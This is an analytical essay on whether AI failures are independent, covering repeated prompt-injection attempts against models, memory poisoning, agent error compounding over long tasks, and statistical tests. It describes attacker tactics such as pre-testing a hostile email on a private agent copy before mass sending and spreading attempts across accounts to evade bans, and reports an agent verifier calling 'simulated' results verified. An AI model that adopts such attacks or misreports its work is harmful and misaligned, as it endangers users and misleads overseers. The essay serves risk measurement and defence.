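Suppose an attacker's first attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, and after each failure the next attempt's chance is 10% higher than the last. The chance of at least one success within fifteen attempts is about 6%, compared with 3% if each attempt's chance stayed at 0.2%. Within fifty attempts, it is 92% compared with 10%. Testers who stopped at fifteen attempts would see only a modest difference and miss most of the risk.

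Both effects can operate at once and cancel out. If an attacker learns at about the rate at which the easy scenarios run out, the measured curve will look much like the independence formula even though the attempts are far from independent. A good fit is therefore weak evidence of independence here. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic reports coding tests in which Shade had 200 attempts to refine its attacks. With the model's extended reasoning switched on, Shade's success rate rose from 0.3% at one attempt to 10.0% at 200, while the independence formula predicts 45%. Any learning by Shade did not outweigh the differences between scenarios.

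A later version of Shade did far better. Gray Swan trained it for longer and on more varied attacks, and then ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios as the old one. Anthropic reports that its success rate against Opus 5 was 90.93% per attempt, up from 2.68%, and that it broke all 40 scenarios within 200 attempts instead of 27. At the old rate, it would take about 88 independent attempts to have the same 91% chance of success. (Safety classifiers sent some requests in both tests to an older model, so these aren't pure measurements of Opus 5, but the new attacker also succeeded against Opus 5 itself.)

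The attempt counts in these results therefore omit earlier tries made in private or against other models. An attack that works the first time may be the product of thousands of such tries, none of which the target's operator sees. The number of attempts used in the simple formula depends on when someone started counting.

Anthropic calls this an extremely permissive test because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it would face. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they attack. The 91% figure is therefore a poor estimate of everyday risk, but it shows how much a low success rate can depend on the attacker's lack of practice.

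### One input, many victims

An attacker can also reuse an attack that works. Anthropic points out that the same email, sent to a thousand inboxes, could compromise every agent that summarises it. Suppose an email that an attacker writes at random has a 0.4% chance of working on any one agent. On average, four of the thousand agents then fail, whether they fail independently or are identical, so that either all of them fail or none do.

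That average holds only if the attacker sends the email without testing it first. Someone who can try emails on their own copy of the agent will discard those that don't work and send one that does. All thousand agents then fail, although a fair sample of emails would have given a failure rate of 0.4%. The agents fail together because of the shared cause, and the attacker's selection greatly increases the number of failures.

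An attack made for one model can also work on others. Gray Swan chose the 1,130 attacks in the July test from a larger collection because they had succeeded against several models. A company that replaces one model with another may therefore keep some of the old model's weaknesses, just as a vote among different models keeps the errors they share.

Some successful attacks have effects that outlast the conversation. *Carry-over* is the effect of an earlier failure on later trials, through memory, files or conversation. In Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*, hostile text led the model to store false information in its memory in five of ten tries.

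Carry-over doesn't affect the chance of a first failure, but it can greatly increase the number of failures. Suppose each session has a 1% chance of exposing an agent to text that corrupts its memory. Over the first hundred sessions, an average of one is corrupted if the operator wipes the memory after each session, compared with 37 if the corruption stays.

### What a fixed set of attacks misses

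A benchmark with a fixed list of attacks can measure differences between scenarios quite well. It is much worse at measuring how attackers learn, because the list was finished before the new model existed and the attacks don't change when the model refuses. It also usually runs each scenario from a clean start, so nothing carries over from earlier ones, and it counts a successful attack once, no matter how many agents the same text could reach.

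A newly released model has another advantage on such a list. Anthropic notes that models which took part in Gray Swan's competitions usually do worse on the resulting benchmark, because people tailored their attacks to them. To keep the comparison fair, Anthropic reasonably reports results only for models that were not targets, but this means each published rate comes from attacks designed for other models. Even Shade, which adapts during its training, runs unchanged against the newest models in the coding tests.

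The published one-attempt rates may overstate the danger from a casual attacker while understating the danger from a patient one. The lists contain attacks that have already worked on several models, so one attempt from the list is probably much more likely to succeed than a novice's first attempt.

Models can also rank differently on different lists. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, on OpenAI's own tests of hidden instructions, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against its sibling Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The order is reversed on Gray Swan's test, where the attack success rate within fifteen attempts was 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. The tests differ in both the attacks and the number of attempts, so it isn't clear which difference is responsible.

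This makes single-attempt figures hard to extend. The headline results for misuse safeguards in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* give the chance of a break within one attempt. For requests about chemical weapons, that chance is 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Compounding these over a hundred attempts would give 99.7% and 76%. Differences between requests would lower the true figures and learning would raise them, but a single-attempt rate doesn't show how large either effect is.

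### How defenders change the odds

The defender can also respond between attempts. Anthropic notes that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection, but benchmarks allow the attacker all 200 attempts regardless.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt has a probability d of ending the campaign, for instance because the company bans the account. If the attacker keeps going until one or the other happens, the chance of eventual success is

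**p/(p + d − pd)**.

If p is 3.1% and d is 10%, the attacker has a 24% chance of succeeding before being detected. Without detection, that chance would be 100%. If p is 0.2% and d is still 10%, it is about 2%, no matter how many attempts the attacker is willing to make. The same per-attempt rate can therefore lead to near-certain failure or to a small risk, depending on how quickly the defender detects the attack.

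A rate limit, which caps the number of requests in a given period, does not change each attempt's chance of success but gives the defender time to act. If the company bans an attacker after five independent attempts, each with a 3.1% chance of success, the attacker has about a 15% chance of succeeding at least once. Opening ten accounts would allow fifty attempts and raise that chance to 79%, so the ban's effectiveness depends on how well the company can recognise the same person across accounts.

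Bans are less useful against prompt injection, because the attacker may have no account with the AI company. The hostile text sits on someone else's web page or arrives in a user's inbox. But the defender can benefit when an attacker reuses the same text. If the same email reaches a thousand agents and each has an independent 1% chance of flagging it, the chance that at least one does is more than 99.99%. The company can then block that text everywhere, though perhaps not before it has done some damage.

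Developers also try to find weaknesses before attackers do. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that learned to attack other models through self-play, so that the company could fix the weaknesses it found before wider deployment. These fixes lower the risk more when attackers search in the same places as the model. If a system has ten equally easy weaknesses and the developer repairs nine, an attacker's chance of success per attempt falls by nine-tenths. The chance falls much less if the repaired weaknesses are ones that no human attacker would have tried.

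Filters that inspect incoming text, which Anthropic calls probes, can lower attackers' success rate per attempt without protecting any scenario from a persistent attacker. On Opus 5, probes reduced the success rate of the stronger version of Shade from 90.93% to 18.21%, but Anthropic reports that Shade still broke all 40 scenarios within 200 attempts. When the older Claude Opus 4.8 was operating a computer, probes lowered the rate from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from seven to eight out of 14.

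Anthropic's strongest setting for browser tasks adds a second filter, which blocks dangerous actions. In the July tests, this setting stopped every attack on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. Without safeguards, 3.70% had succeeded. Anthropic argues that an attack must defeat the two filters independently because one examines incoming data and the other outgoing actions. Working at different points makes the filters less likely to fail on the same attack, but as with the company's three monitors, the added protection depends on how often the second filter misses attacks that have passed the first.

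One safeguard made attacks easier. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possible hacking, it redirects the request to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8. Nearly nine in ten of those led to a successful attack, compared with none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The overall success rate of 56.87% averages these two rates.

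## Do errors on a long task arrive independently?

An AI agent working alone on a long job can make a mistake at any step, even without an attacker, and one mistake may spoil the result. If every step carried the same independent risk, the chance of success would fall exponentially with the length of the job. Ord (2025) argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that this is roughly what happens.

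His data came from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR had given agents 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and had timed people on the same tasks. It describes an agent by its *50% horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. Ord found that a constant hazard rate per minute of human time fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve. The 50% horizon is then a half-life. If we call it T, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

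**0.5^(t/T)**.

An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Ord suggested that a long task is a string of subtasks, all of which the agent must get right, and that failures on them are independent. If so, agents must also be bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. He claimed only that success rates roughly followed this pattern on one set of tasks.

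By the same formula, this agent's 99% horizon is only 52 seconds, about a seventieth of its half-life. METR had found that 50% horizons were doubling every seven months, so Ord estimated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

### A falling hazard rate

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter to Ord's formula. The chance of success becomes

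**0.5^((t/T)^k)**,

where k is called the shape. With k = 1 this is Ord's constant hazard rate. If k is below 1 the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, and if k is above 1 it rises. Hamilton got a value below 1 for every model.

In February, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that his own hypothesis was probably wrong. He was persuaded because the extra parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since an extra parameter always improves a fit. He estimated the parameter at about 0.6 for the typical agent and about 0.37 for people. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives Hamilton's range for leading models as 0.6 to 0.9.

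The table compares three workers who all succeed on half of one-hour tasks.

| Shape k | Success at 2 hours | At 4 hours | At 8 hours | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard rate) | 25% | 6% | 0.4% | 52 seconds |
| 0.6 (typical agent) | 35% | 20% | 9% | 3 seconds |
| 0.37 (people) | 41% | 31% | 22% | 0.04 seconds |

For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, a lower shape parameter k raises the success rate on tasks longer than an hour and reduces it on shorter ones. If k = 0.6, Ord's original formula predicts only about a third of the agent's actual success rate on four-hour tasks. The formula also greatly overestimates the length of tasks the agent can complete with high reliability. If the 99% horizon is 3 seconds and horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon trails the 50% horizon by about six years, rather than the four that Ord's formula implies.

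The last column shouldn't be taken too seriously, though. Nobody does a task in 0.04 seconds, so the curve is meaningless in that range. METR's own curve is log-logistic, with success probability 1/(1 + (t/T)^β), and it fits the data slightly better than the Weibull. Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the log-logistic one. At that ratio the 3 seconds would become about a minute, close to the constant-hazard estimate. He slightly preferred the Weibull because he found it more plausible before looking at the data, but his main conclusion was that nobody knows the 99% horizon.

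### Safer agents or easier tasks?

Hamilton's curve can't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task, because METR compared success on short tasks with success on different, longer ones, rather than following agents through one task minute by minute. Tasks of the same length can differ a great deal in difficulty. Even if each task has a constant failure rate, combining tasks with different rates makes the rate appear to fall, as it did with Proschan's aeroplanes.

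Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent and half are hard, with a half-life of four hours on the easy ones and 15 minutes on the hard ones. The agent succeeds on 45% of one-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. If its hazard rate were the same on all tasks, a 45% success rate at one hour would imply only 4% at four hours. The agent's hazard rate is constant within each task, but nearly all the long tasks it completes are easy ones. Ord himself raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

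Zhao assumed that tasks follow Weibull curves with the same shape and differ only by a multiplier on the hazard rate. On that assumption, a shape of 0.6 fitted to the curve shows only that the shape within each task is at least 0.6. The hazard rate within a task could therefore be falling, constant or rising, and no amount of data of the same kind would settle which.

Repeated runs are more informative, and they suggest that tasks differ widely in difficulty. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which all the runs at a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. An anonymous paper he discusses used the repeated runs to correct for difficulty and got shapes *above* 1, meaning that agents become more likely to fail as they go.

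As with SketchyBot's good first year, the two explanations lead to the same prediction for the current task but different predictions for the next one. An agent that had become safer might keep its advantage on a second, unrelated task, while one that had just been given an easy task would start again at the average error rate.

### The same steps in a longer task

All of this assumes that the first hour of a four-hour task is about as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption on a problem where he could check every step. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, received a starting number and two lists, and had to repeatedly multiply by the next number on one list and add the next number on the other. Each problem had a 24-step version and a 48-step version with the same first 24 steps.

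The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 runs (72%) when the task continued to step 48. If errors arrived independently at a constant rate, the model would get all 48 steps right in about 76% of runs (87% squared), which is higher than the 72% it achieved on just the first 24 steps of the longer task.

The model then did much worse on the second half. The share of runs with all 48 steps right was about 50 percentage points lower than a constant rate across the two halves would have given. In a repeat of the experiment, among runs that were correct through step 18, the model failed on steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% of runs when those were the last steps and in 13.4% when more steps followed. Part of the cause was that a longer task means longer lists in the prompt, which seemed to account for more of the effect than anything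 else Zhao varied.

A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop when he doubled the task from 48 steps to 96. Both models are small and the problem is artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to stronger agents. But *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports a hazard rate that rises during a task, and advises companies to plan for a lower success rate than compounding predicts.

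### Twenty coding requests in a row

Programmers often give an agent a series of requests on the same code, so short jobs add up to a long one. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, built a benchmark for this from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. BOBA-Bench has 280 chains of 20 requests. The agent starts each request in a fresh conversation, with the code as it left it after the previous request. Hidden tests then check the new feature and everything the code could do before. The agent never learns the result, and it gets the next request even if it failed. Ten models each attempted every chain eight times.

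On average, the agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time. If errors were independent, they would have a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of getting through a chain of 20 requests without a mistake. They did so in 39% of chains. They finished 51% of chains with fully working code, because they sometimes recovered from earlier mistakes. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, finished 67% of its chains with working code, and the worst, Claude Opus 4.8, finished 39%.

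So the simple formula predicts the first mistake well. Cuadron and Gupta also calculated each model's rate of first failures, counting only chains that were still free of mistakes, and compounded it over 20 requests. The prediction was never more than 3 percentage points too high. The table shows results for four of the ten models, on their first attempts.

| Model | First failures per request, requests 1–5 | Requests 16–20 | No mistakes in 20, predicted | No mistakes in 20, measured |
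|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 3.5% | 56.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.3% | 6.7% | 39.0% | 36.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.1% | 5.4% | 33.5% | 32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.8% | 7.4% | 28.7% | 27.5% |

This is weaker evidence for independence than it looks. The predicted figures use an average rate from the same chains, and moderate variation around that average hardly changes the total, as SketchyBot's alternating months showed. GPT-6 Astra's rate doubled between the first five requests and the last five, yet the formula was only 3 points off.

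The chains also differed greatly in difficulty. On the first attempt, all ten models completed 46 of the chains and none completed 44 others. If the models had failed independently, we would expect less than one chain of each kind. Such differences should make the average hazard rate fall. It didn't fall for any model, so something was probably pushing it up. One possible cause is that an agent further along has more earlier work to break. The share of first failures that broke something that used to work rose from about 38% in the first five requests to about half in the middle ten. But it fell back to 38% in the last five, so this can't fully explain why the hazard rate didn't fall.

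When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, their first failures fell on the same request in 44.6% of cases, compared with the 5.4% expected if the positions were independent. Repeating a chain with the same model also helped much less than it would have if the attempts were independent. Eight independent attempts, each with a 51% chance of success, would include at least one success 99.7% of the time, but on average a model completed only 71% of the chains at least once in its eight attempts.

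Some of the overlap may come from the benchmark. An AI model wrote the requests from the hidden tests, and another model later judged that in 795 of the 4,787 failures the test was stricter than the request or conflicted with it. A badly worded request makes the task harder for every agent that reads it. Few of the requests were impossible, since another model or another attempt passed nearly every request that an agent failed. People also write badly worded requests, so this kind of shared cause would exist outside the benchmark too.

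### Which failure rate to compound

Cuadron and Gupta give several failure rates per request, and they look contradictory until we see what each one counts.

| Failures per request | What counts as a failure | Chance of 20 successes if compounded |
|---|---|---|
| 3–6%, depending on the model | The first mistake in a chain | 29–57% |
| 5% | A mistake on a request taken alone | 36% |
| 8.6% | Any new mistake, including those after the first | 17% |
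| 26% | Any new mistake, or an old one that is still there | 0.2% |

The bottom row comes from the share of requests that the agents completed within the chains, which ranged from 66% to 84% across models and averaged 74%. One unrepaired mistake in request 3 can count against every request from 3 to 20. If Cuadron and Gupta stop counting at the first broken test, the range becomes 77% to 89%. We still couldn't compound these rates, because they include the failed request of every broken chain but leave out the later requests of that chain.

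Only the rate in the top row belongs in the formula. Compounding the 74% would suggest that agents almost never get through 20 requests without a mistake, when they do so about two times in five. A failure rate estimated from a working system's log can mislead in the same way, because one fault may have produced dozens of entries.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Agents make new mistakes more often after the first one because they build on broken code. This is another example of carry-over, like the hostile text in an agent's memory described above, but here the problem comes from the agent's own error.

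Cuadron and Gupta had five models continue after an undetected mistake, and counted only failures of the next request's own tests. The failure rate was 18 percentage points higher on average than after a request that had gone well. Part of this difference arises because requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder. To account for this, Cuadron and Gupta gave three of the models the same requests again, this time on the developers' own code.

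| Model | Failures on the developers' code | Failures on its own broken code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% |

Broken code roughly doubled the failure rate of the first two models and more than quadrupled that of the third, though chance could explain the difference for Fable 5. Who had written the code made little difference. When an agent's earlier work had passed all its tests, its next request succeeded about as often as requests on human code, within 4 percentage points for every model.

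An agent's errors can also affect its later turns through the conversation. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words, each with a number. In every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having the right total after 15 turns. Sinha and colleagues then scored each turn by whether the model had added correctly to its previous total, right or wrong, so an old mistake did not count twice. Accuracy still fell as the turns went by.

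Models might make more errors late in a conversation simply because long conversations are harder to handle. One experiment separated this from the effect of past errors by rewriting the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measuring its errors at turn 100. The more errors the model saw in its own past answers, the more it made. Larger models coped well with the length of the conversation, but not with the errors. Language models learn to continue text in the way that fits it best, so a text full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely.

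Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Deleting the history also helped models that answered directly. Since most agents now reason before they act, this form of carry-over may matter less than it did in 2025. But neither reasoning nor clearing the conversation repairs broken code. When Cuadron and Gupta restored the same code in a fresh conversation, the agents did no better.

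Carry-over begins only after a first mistake, so the simple formula could come close for chains without any mistake even though later requests went much worse in chains that had one.

### Do agents notice their mistakes?

The agents in BOBA-Bench ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but this barely helped. Requests failed the hidden tests 8.6% of the time overall, and 8.3% when the agent's last test run had passed. Errors in the agent's tests and code aren't independent, because the agent writes both from the same reading of the request. If it misunderstands the request, its code will be wrong but still pass its tests.

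A second model was not much better at finding the errors. Cuadron and Gupta asked each of the ten models to review pairs of solutions to the same request, one right and one wrong. Overall, they were right 53% of the time. Seven of them accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong solutions, while the other three, all from OpenAI, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Each OpenAI model also accepted more of its own wrong solutions (68% to 82%) than of other models' (37% to 52%).

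Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on question-answering tasks, and trace each failure back to where it began. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the end, such as a web page that did not contain what the agent thought it did. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the contradiction. One verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the results as verified.

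The early start is consistent with a falling hazard rate, since under a steady rate a run's only fault would fall near the middle on average. But a run often takes longer after something goes wrong, because agents repeat steps or wait for replies, and in a longer run the same fault appears earlier relative to the run's total length.

Wang and colleagues also report that an agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, and that no response fully removed the error. However, they studied only runs that failed, and for each run they recorded a fault whose effects lasted until the failure, which excluded any fault an agent had repaired. In several runs they did find genuine mistakes that the agents later corrected. Their results describe how repairs go wrong, typically because the agent changes its next action but keeps the false belief behind it. They can't be used to estimate how often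 repairs succeed.

### What detection and repair change

BOBA-Bench gives some idea of how often agents recover by themselves. Between 14% and 33% of the tests that failed during a chain passed again later, depending on the model, and most of those repairs came within one or two requests. Recovering a whole chain is harder because all its failing tests have to pass. Of 1,697 attempts that broke at some point, 360 ended with everything working.

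A simple model shows what this does to the total. Suppose the code is either working or broken. Working code breaks with probability a at each request, and broken code returns to full working order with probability b. After n requests, the chance that the code works is

**b/(a + b) + a/(a + b) × (1 − a − b)ⁿ**.

With no repair, b is zero and the formula reduces to (1 − a)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. With any repair, the chance of success levels off at b/(a + b), where new breakages and repairs balance. The table uses a = 4.6%, which gives the measured 39% chance of no mistakes in 20 requests.

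| Chance of full repair at each request | Working after 20 requests | Working after 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39% | 0.9% |
| 3% | 52% | 39% |
| 5% | 58% | 52% |
| 50% | 92% | 92% |

The measured 51% corresponds to a repair chance of a little under 3% per request. Even this small chance makes a big difference over 100 requests, because without repair, compounding errors would leave almost no chance of working code. The real chance of working code after 100 requests would probably be lower than 39%, because the model ignores carry-over. Once code is broken, further mistakes become more likely, and the agent must then repair all of them.

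In one test, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent after each failed request except the last that verification had failed, without saying how, and gave it one chance to repair the code before the next request. The average success rate on whole chains rose from 51% to 59%. The gains ranged from 1 percentage point for GPT-5.6 Sol to 22 for GLM-5.3, and those for three of the ten models could be due to chance. In the simple model, a rise to 59% corresponds to a repair chance of about 5%.

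The message worked because repairing a mistake kept it from causing further failures. In an earlier version of the experiment, with five models, the next request failed 3% to 12% of the time after a successful repair and 23% to 31% after an unsuccessful one. The mistakes that agents repaired were probably easier, which would exaggerate the difference. With repairs, the share of chains in which an agent broke something that used to work also rose by 3 to 9 percentage points, since an agent sent back to fix one thing may damage another.

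More specific feedback led to more repairs. Claude Opus 5.5 made a repair in 44.5% of cases when told which tests had failed, compared with 16.8% when given the bare message once and 28.8% when given it up to four times. Rare false alarms did little harm. In tests with two models, wrongly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered the completion rate by at most 2 percentage points, but rejecting one in two eliminated most of the gain.

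Fixing a mistake afterward works only if the mistake can be undone. An agent that deletes the only copy of a database at request 7 has failed, however good its code is at request 20. The agent has to avoid such mistakes entirely, and its chance of doing so falls with each request. A check can still help if it comes before the action takes effect. If it catches a share c of the mistakes, whatever their kind, the failure rate per request drops from a to a(1 − c). At 4.6% per request, catching half of the mistakes in time raises the chance of a clean run of 20 requests from 39% to 63%, and catching 90% raises it to 91%. Over 100 requests, the chances with these two checks fall to 10% and 63%.

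## How can the independence assumption be tested?

As the BOBA-Bench results showed, comparing one predicted total with one measured total is a weak test of independence. Better tests use the order and grouping of the failures, so they need a detailed record that contains some failures.

### What to record

Each trial in the test should be the same unit that the repeated-risk argument counts. To estimate the risk over the next hundred conversations, a tester should count conversations with at least one failure, not failed queries. This can remove some dependence, because several failures within one conversation then count once.

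The trials should come from the operational profile, which means that a test case must be as likely to come up in testing as in real use, as Salako and Zhao point out. If testers deliberately scatter hard queries among easy ones, a success may usually follow a failure, which makes failures look less clustered than they would be for real users.

The record should keep the trials in order and note what they share, such as the user, topic, session and model version. It should also name the grader. If one automatic grader marks every answer and wrongly fails a certain kind of correct answer, the log will contain a cluster of false failures.

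An analyst can group the trials in many ways and should choose the groupings before looking at the results, because even if the trials are independent, on average one grouping in twenty will look significant at the usual 5% threshold.

### A log with 100 failures

Suppose a log contains 10,000 queries in order, 100 of them failed, and 20 of those failures were directly followed by another failure. If the queries were independent, each failure would have about a 1% chance of being followed by another, so we would expect only about one such pair.

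Klotz (1973), in *Statistical Inference in Bernoulli Trials with Dependence*, provided a simple model for such data. It is the same two-state chain that Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi use, in which the chance of failure depends only on whether the previous trial failed. Klotz described it by the overall failure rate p and the chance λ that the trial after a failure also fails. The calculation takes five steps:

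1. The failure rate after a failure is λ = 20/100, or 20%.
2. The other 80 failures came after one of the 9,900 successes, so the failure rate after a success is 0.81%.
3. The correlation between neighbouring queries is ρ = (λ − p)/(1 − p), or 0.19.
4. Clustering makes the estimate of p less certain. Its variance grows by a factor of about (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), or 1.5, so the 10,000 queries tell us as much about p as 6,800 independent ones would. The 95% confidence interval widens from 0.80–1.20% to 0.76–1.24%.
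5. Starting from an arbitrary moment, the chance of at least one failure in the next 100 queries is 1 − 0.99 × 0.9919⁹⁹, or 56%. Independence would give 63%.

A query is about 25 times as likely to fail after a failure as after a success, but the risk over 100 queries changes by only seven percentage points because the runs of failures are short. The 100 failures form 80 runs, with an average length of 1.25 queries.

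### What each test detects

Comparing the failure rate after a failure with the rate after a success detects only dependence between consecutive queries. The table shows what we would expect from four logs, each with 10,000 queries and about 100 failures. Each log contains 100 queries from each of 100 users, mixed together at random.

| What links the failures | Failures directly after a failure | Failures in each half of the log | Variance between users, relative to independence |
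|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 50 and 50 | 1 |
| A failure raises the next query's risk to 20% | 20 | 50 and 50 | About 1 |
| The failure rate rises from 0.2% to 1.8% halfway | 1.6 | 10 and 90 | About 1 |
| One user in ten has a 10% failure rate, the rest have none | 1 | 50 and 50 | 10 |

Each kind of dependence shows up clearly in one column and barely in the others. For the last row, the first test would also detect the clusters if the log were sorted by user.

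A *runs test* counts the unbroken stretches of successes and failures. The log in the worked example has about 161, while the expected number under independence is 199, with a standard deviation of 2. If the data follow Klotz's model and p is unknown, this is the most powerful unbiased test of independence. An analyst can also test independence by shuffling the outcomes thousands of times and counting the pairs of neighbouring failures each time. Five or more such pairs would appear in about one shuffle in 300, and 20 would almost never appear. Shuffling also works for other patterns, such as the longest run of failures, and an analyst who already knows that users differ can shuffle within each user's queries.

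Shuffling a log of outcomes tests whether their order matters. If it does not, the outcomes are exchangeable in de Finetti's sense, which is a weaker condition than independence. A log from a system with a constant but unknown failure rate will pass this test, because every order of the same outcomes is equally probable. Finding out whether the failure rate varies between users, systems or model versions requires data from several of them.

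Comparing groups provides those draws. If every group has n trials and every trial has the same independent chance p of failure, the number of failures per group has variance np(1 − p). If the failure rate itself varies between groups with variance v, the total is

**np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)v**.

In the table's last row, the first term is 0.99 and the second is 8.91, which gives the tenfold excess. The second term grows roughly as n², so differences are easier to detect in large groups.

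*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) reports such an excess. Broadwater sent four models about 225 prompts from a safety benchmark, three times each, with the setting that controls randomness at zero. The worst model failed on 31.9% of attempts. If every attempt had independently had that chance of failure, the model would have passed all three attempts on 32% of the prompts. It did so on about two-thirds, because its failures were concentrated in the remaining prompts.

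If each case is attempted several times, an analyst can also plot the share of cases with at least one failure within k attempts and compare it with 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A curve below the formula suggests a mixture of easy and hard cases, as in most of the system-card results on prompt injection. A curve above it suggests that something raises the risk from one attempt to the next. The attempts must stay in their original order, since averaging over all orders would erase any sign of learning.

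The hazard rate at each trial contains the same information in a form that shows when the risk changes. If the hazard rate falls, the system may be becoming safer, or the cases may differ in risk, as Proschan's aeroplanes did. If trials continue after a failure, the failure rate across all cases at each trial helps separate these explanations. Suppose half the cases never fail and half fail 10% of the time. The hazard rate falls as the failing cases drop out, but the overall failure rate stays at 5%. If the system were becoming safer with use, the overall rate would fall too.

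### Errors on a telephone line

Real data can contain several kinds of dependence at once. *Confidence Limits for Digital Error Rates from Dependent Transmissions* (Crow and Miles, 1977) applied Klotz's model to a test of German telephone lines. The first 20,000 transmissions contained 38 errors, and 13 of them came directly after another error. If errors were independent, the expected number would be 0.07. The error rate was therefore 34% directly after an error and 0.19% overall. The confidence interval for the overall rate was about 1.4 times as wide as it would be if errors were independent.

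Crow and Miles then checked whether the chance of an error depended only on the previous transmission. The sequence error, correct, error occurred twice, although Klotz's model predicted only 0.03 occurrences, so the chance of an error also depended on earlier transmissions. They kept the model as an approximation because 38 errors were too few to estimate a more complicated one well.

The next 20,000 transmissions contained no errors, and the 20,000 after that contained 14. If the chain fitted to the first block had still applied, the probability of an error-free second block would have been less than one in ten billion, so the error rate itself must have changed. A forecast from the first block that allowed for the clusters would have been slightly more cautious, but it would still have predicted 38 errors for the second block.

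### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

The best-known direct test of independence compared different programs on the same input. In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority result. The Airbus A310 already used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. Predictions of how well this approach would work usually assumed that the programs would fail independently.

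In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that would decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. All the students worked from the same specification. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then ran on a million random inputs alongside a trusted reference version. A program counted as failing on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference.

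Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the programs failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would be expected to fail together on 127 of the million inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*. Knight and Leveson found 1,255 such inputs. At least three programs failed on 704 of these, compared with fewer than one expected under independence, and eight programs failed together on two inputs.

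About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program, and the shared ones appeared at both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not at the limited precision the programs used.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected that the programs were small, the testing was inadequate and the students had followed no rigorous development process. They pointed to their own experiment at UCLA, where the 82 faults found before acceptance included only one identical pair. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They added that the UCLA group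 had published no failure rates. A later NASA experiment, in which one of the critics took part, used 20 programs and a method close to UCLA's, and it also rejected independence.

The critics could still be right that a stricter process would reduce shared failures, since none of these experiments compared processes. Knight and Leveson also did not claim that voting was useless. In their data, voting among three programs reduced the average failure rate from 0.07% to 0.004%, though it would have fallen to about 0.0001% if the failures had been independent.

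### Why programs written separately fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why separate work does not produce independent failures. Define the difficulty d of an input as the share of all the programs people might write to the specification that would fail on it. The argument has three steps:

1. On an input of difficulty d, two programs picked at random both fail with probability d².
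2. On a random input, the chance that both fail is therefore the average of d².
3. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance. The average difficulty is the overall failure rate p, so the chance that both fail is

**p² + the variance of d**.

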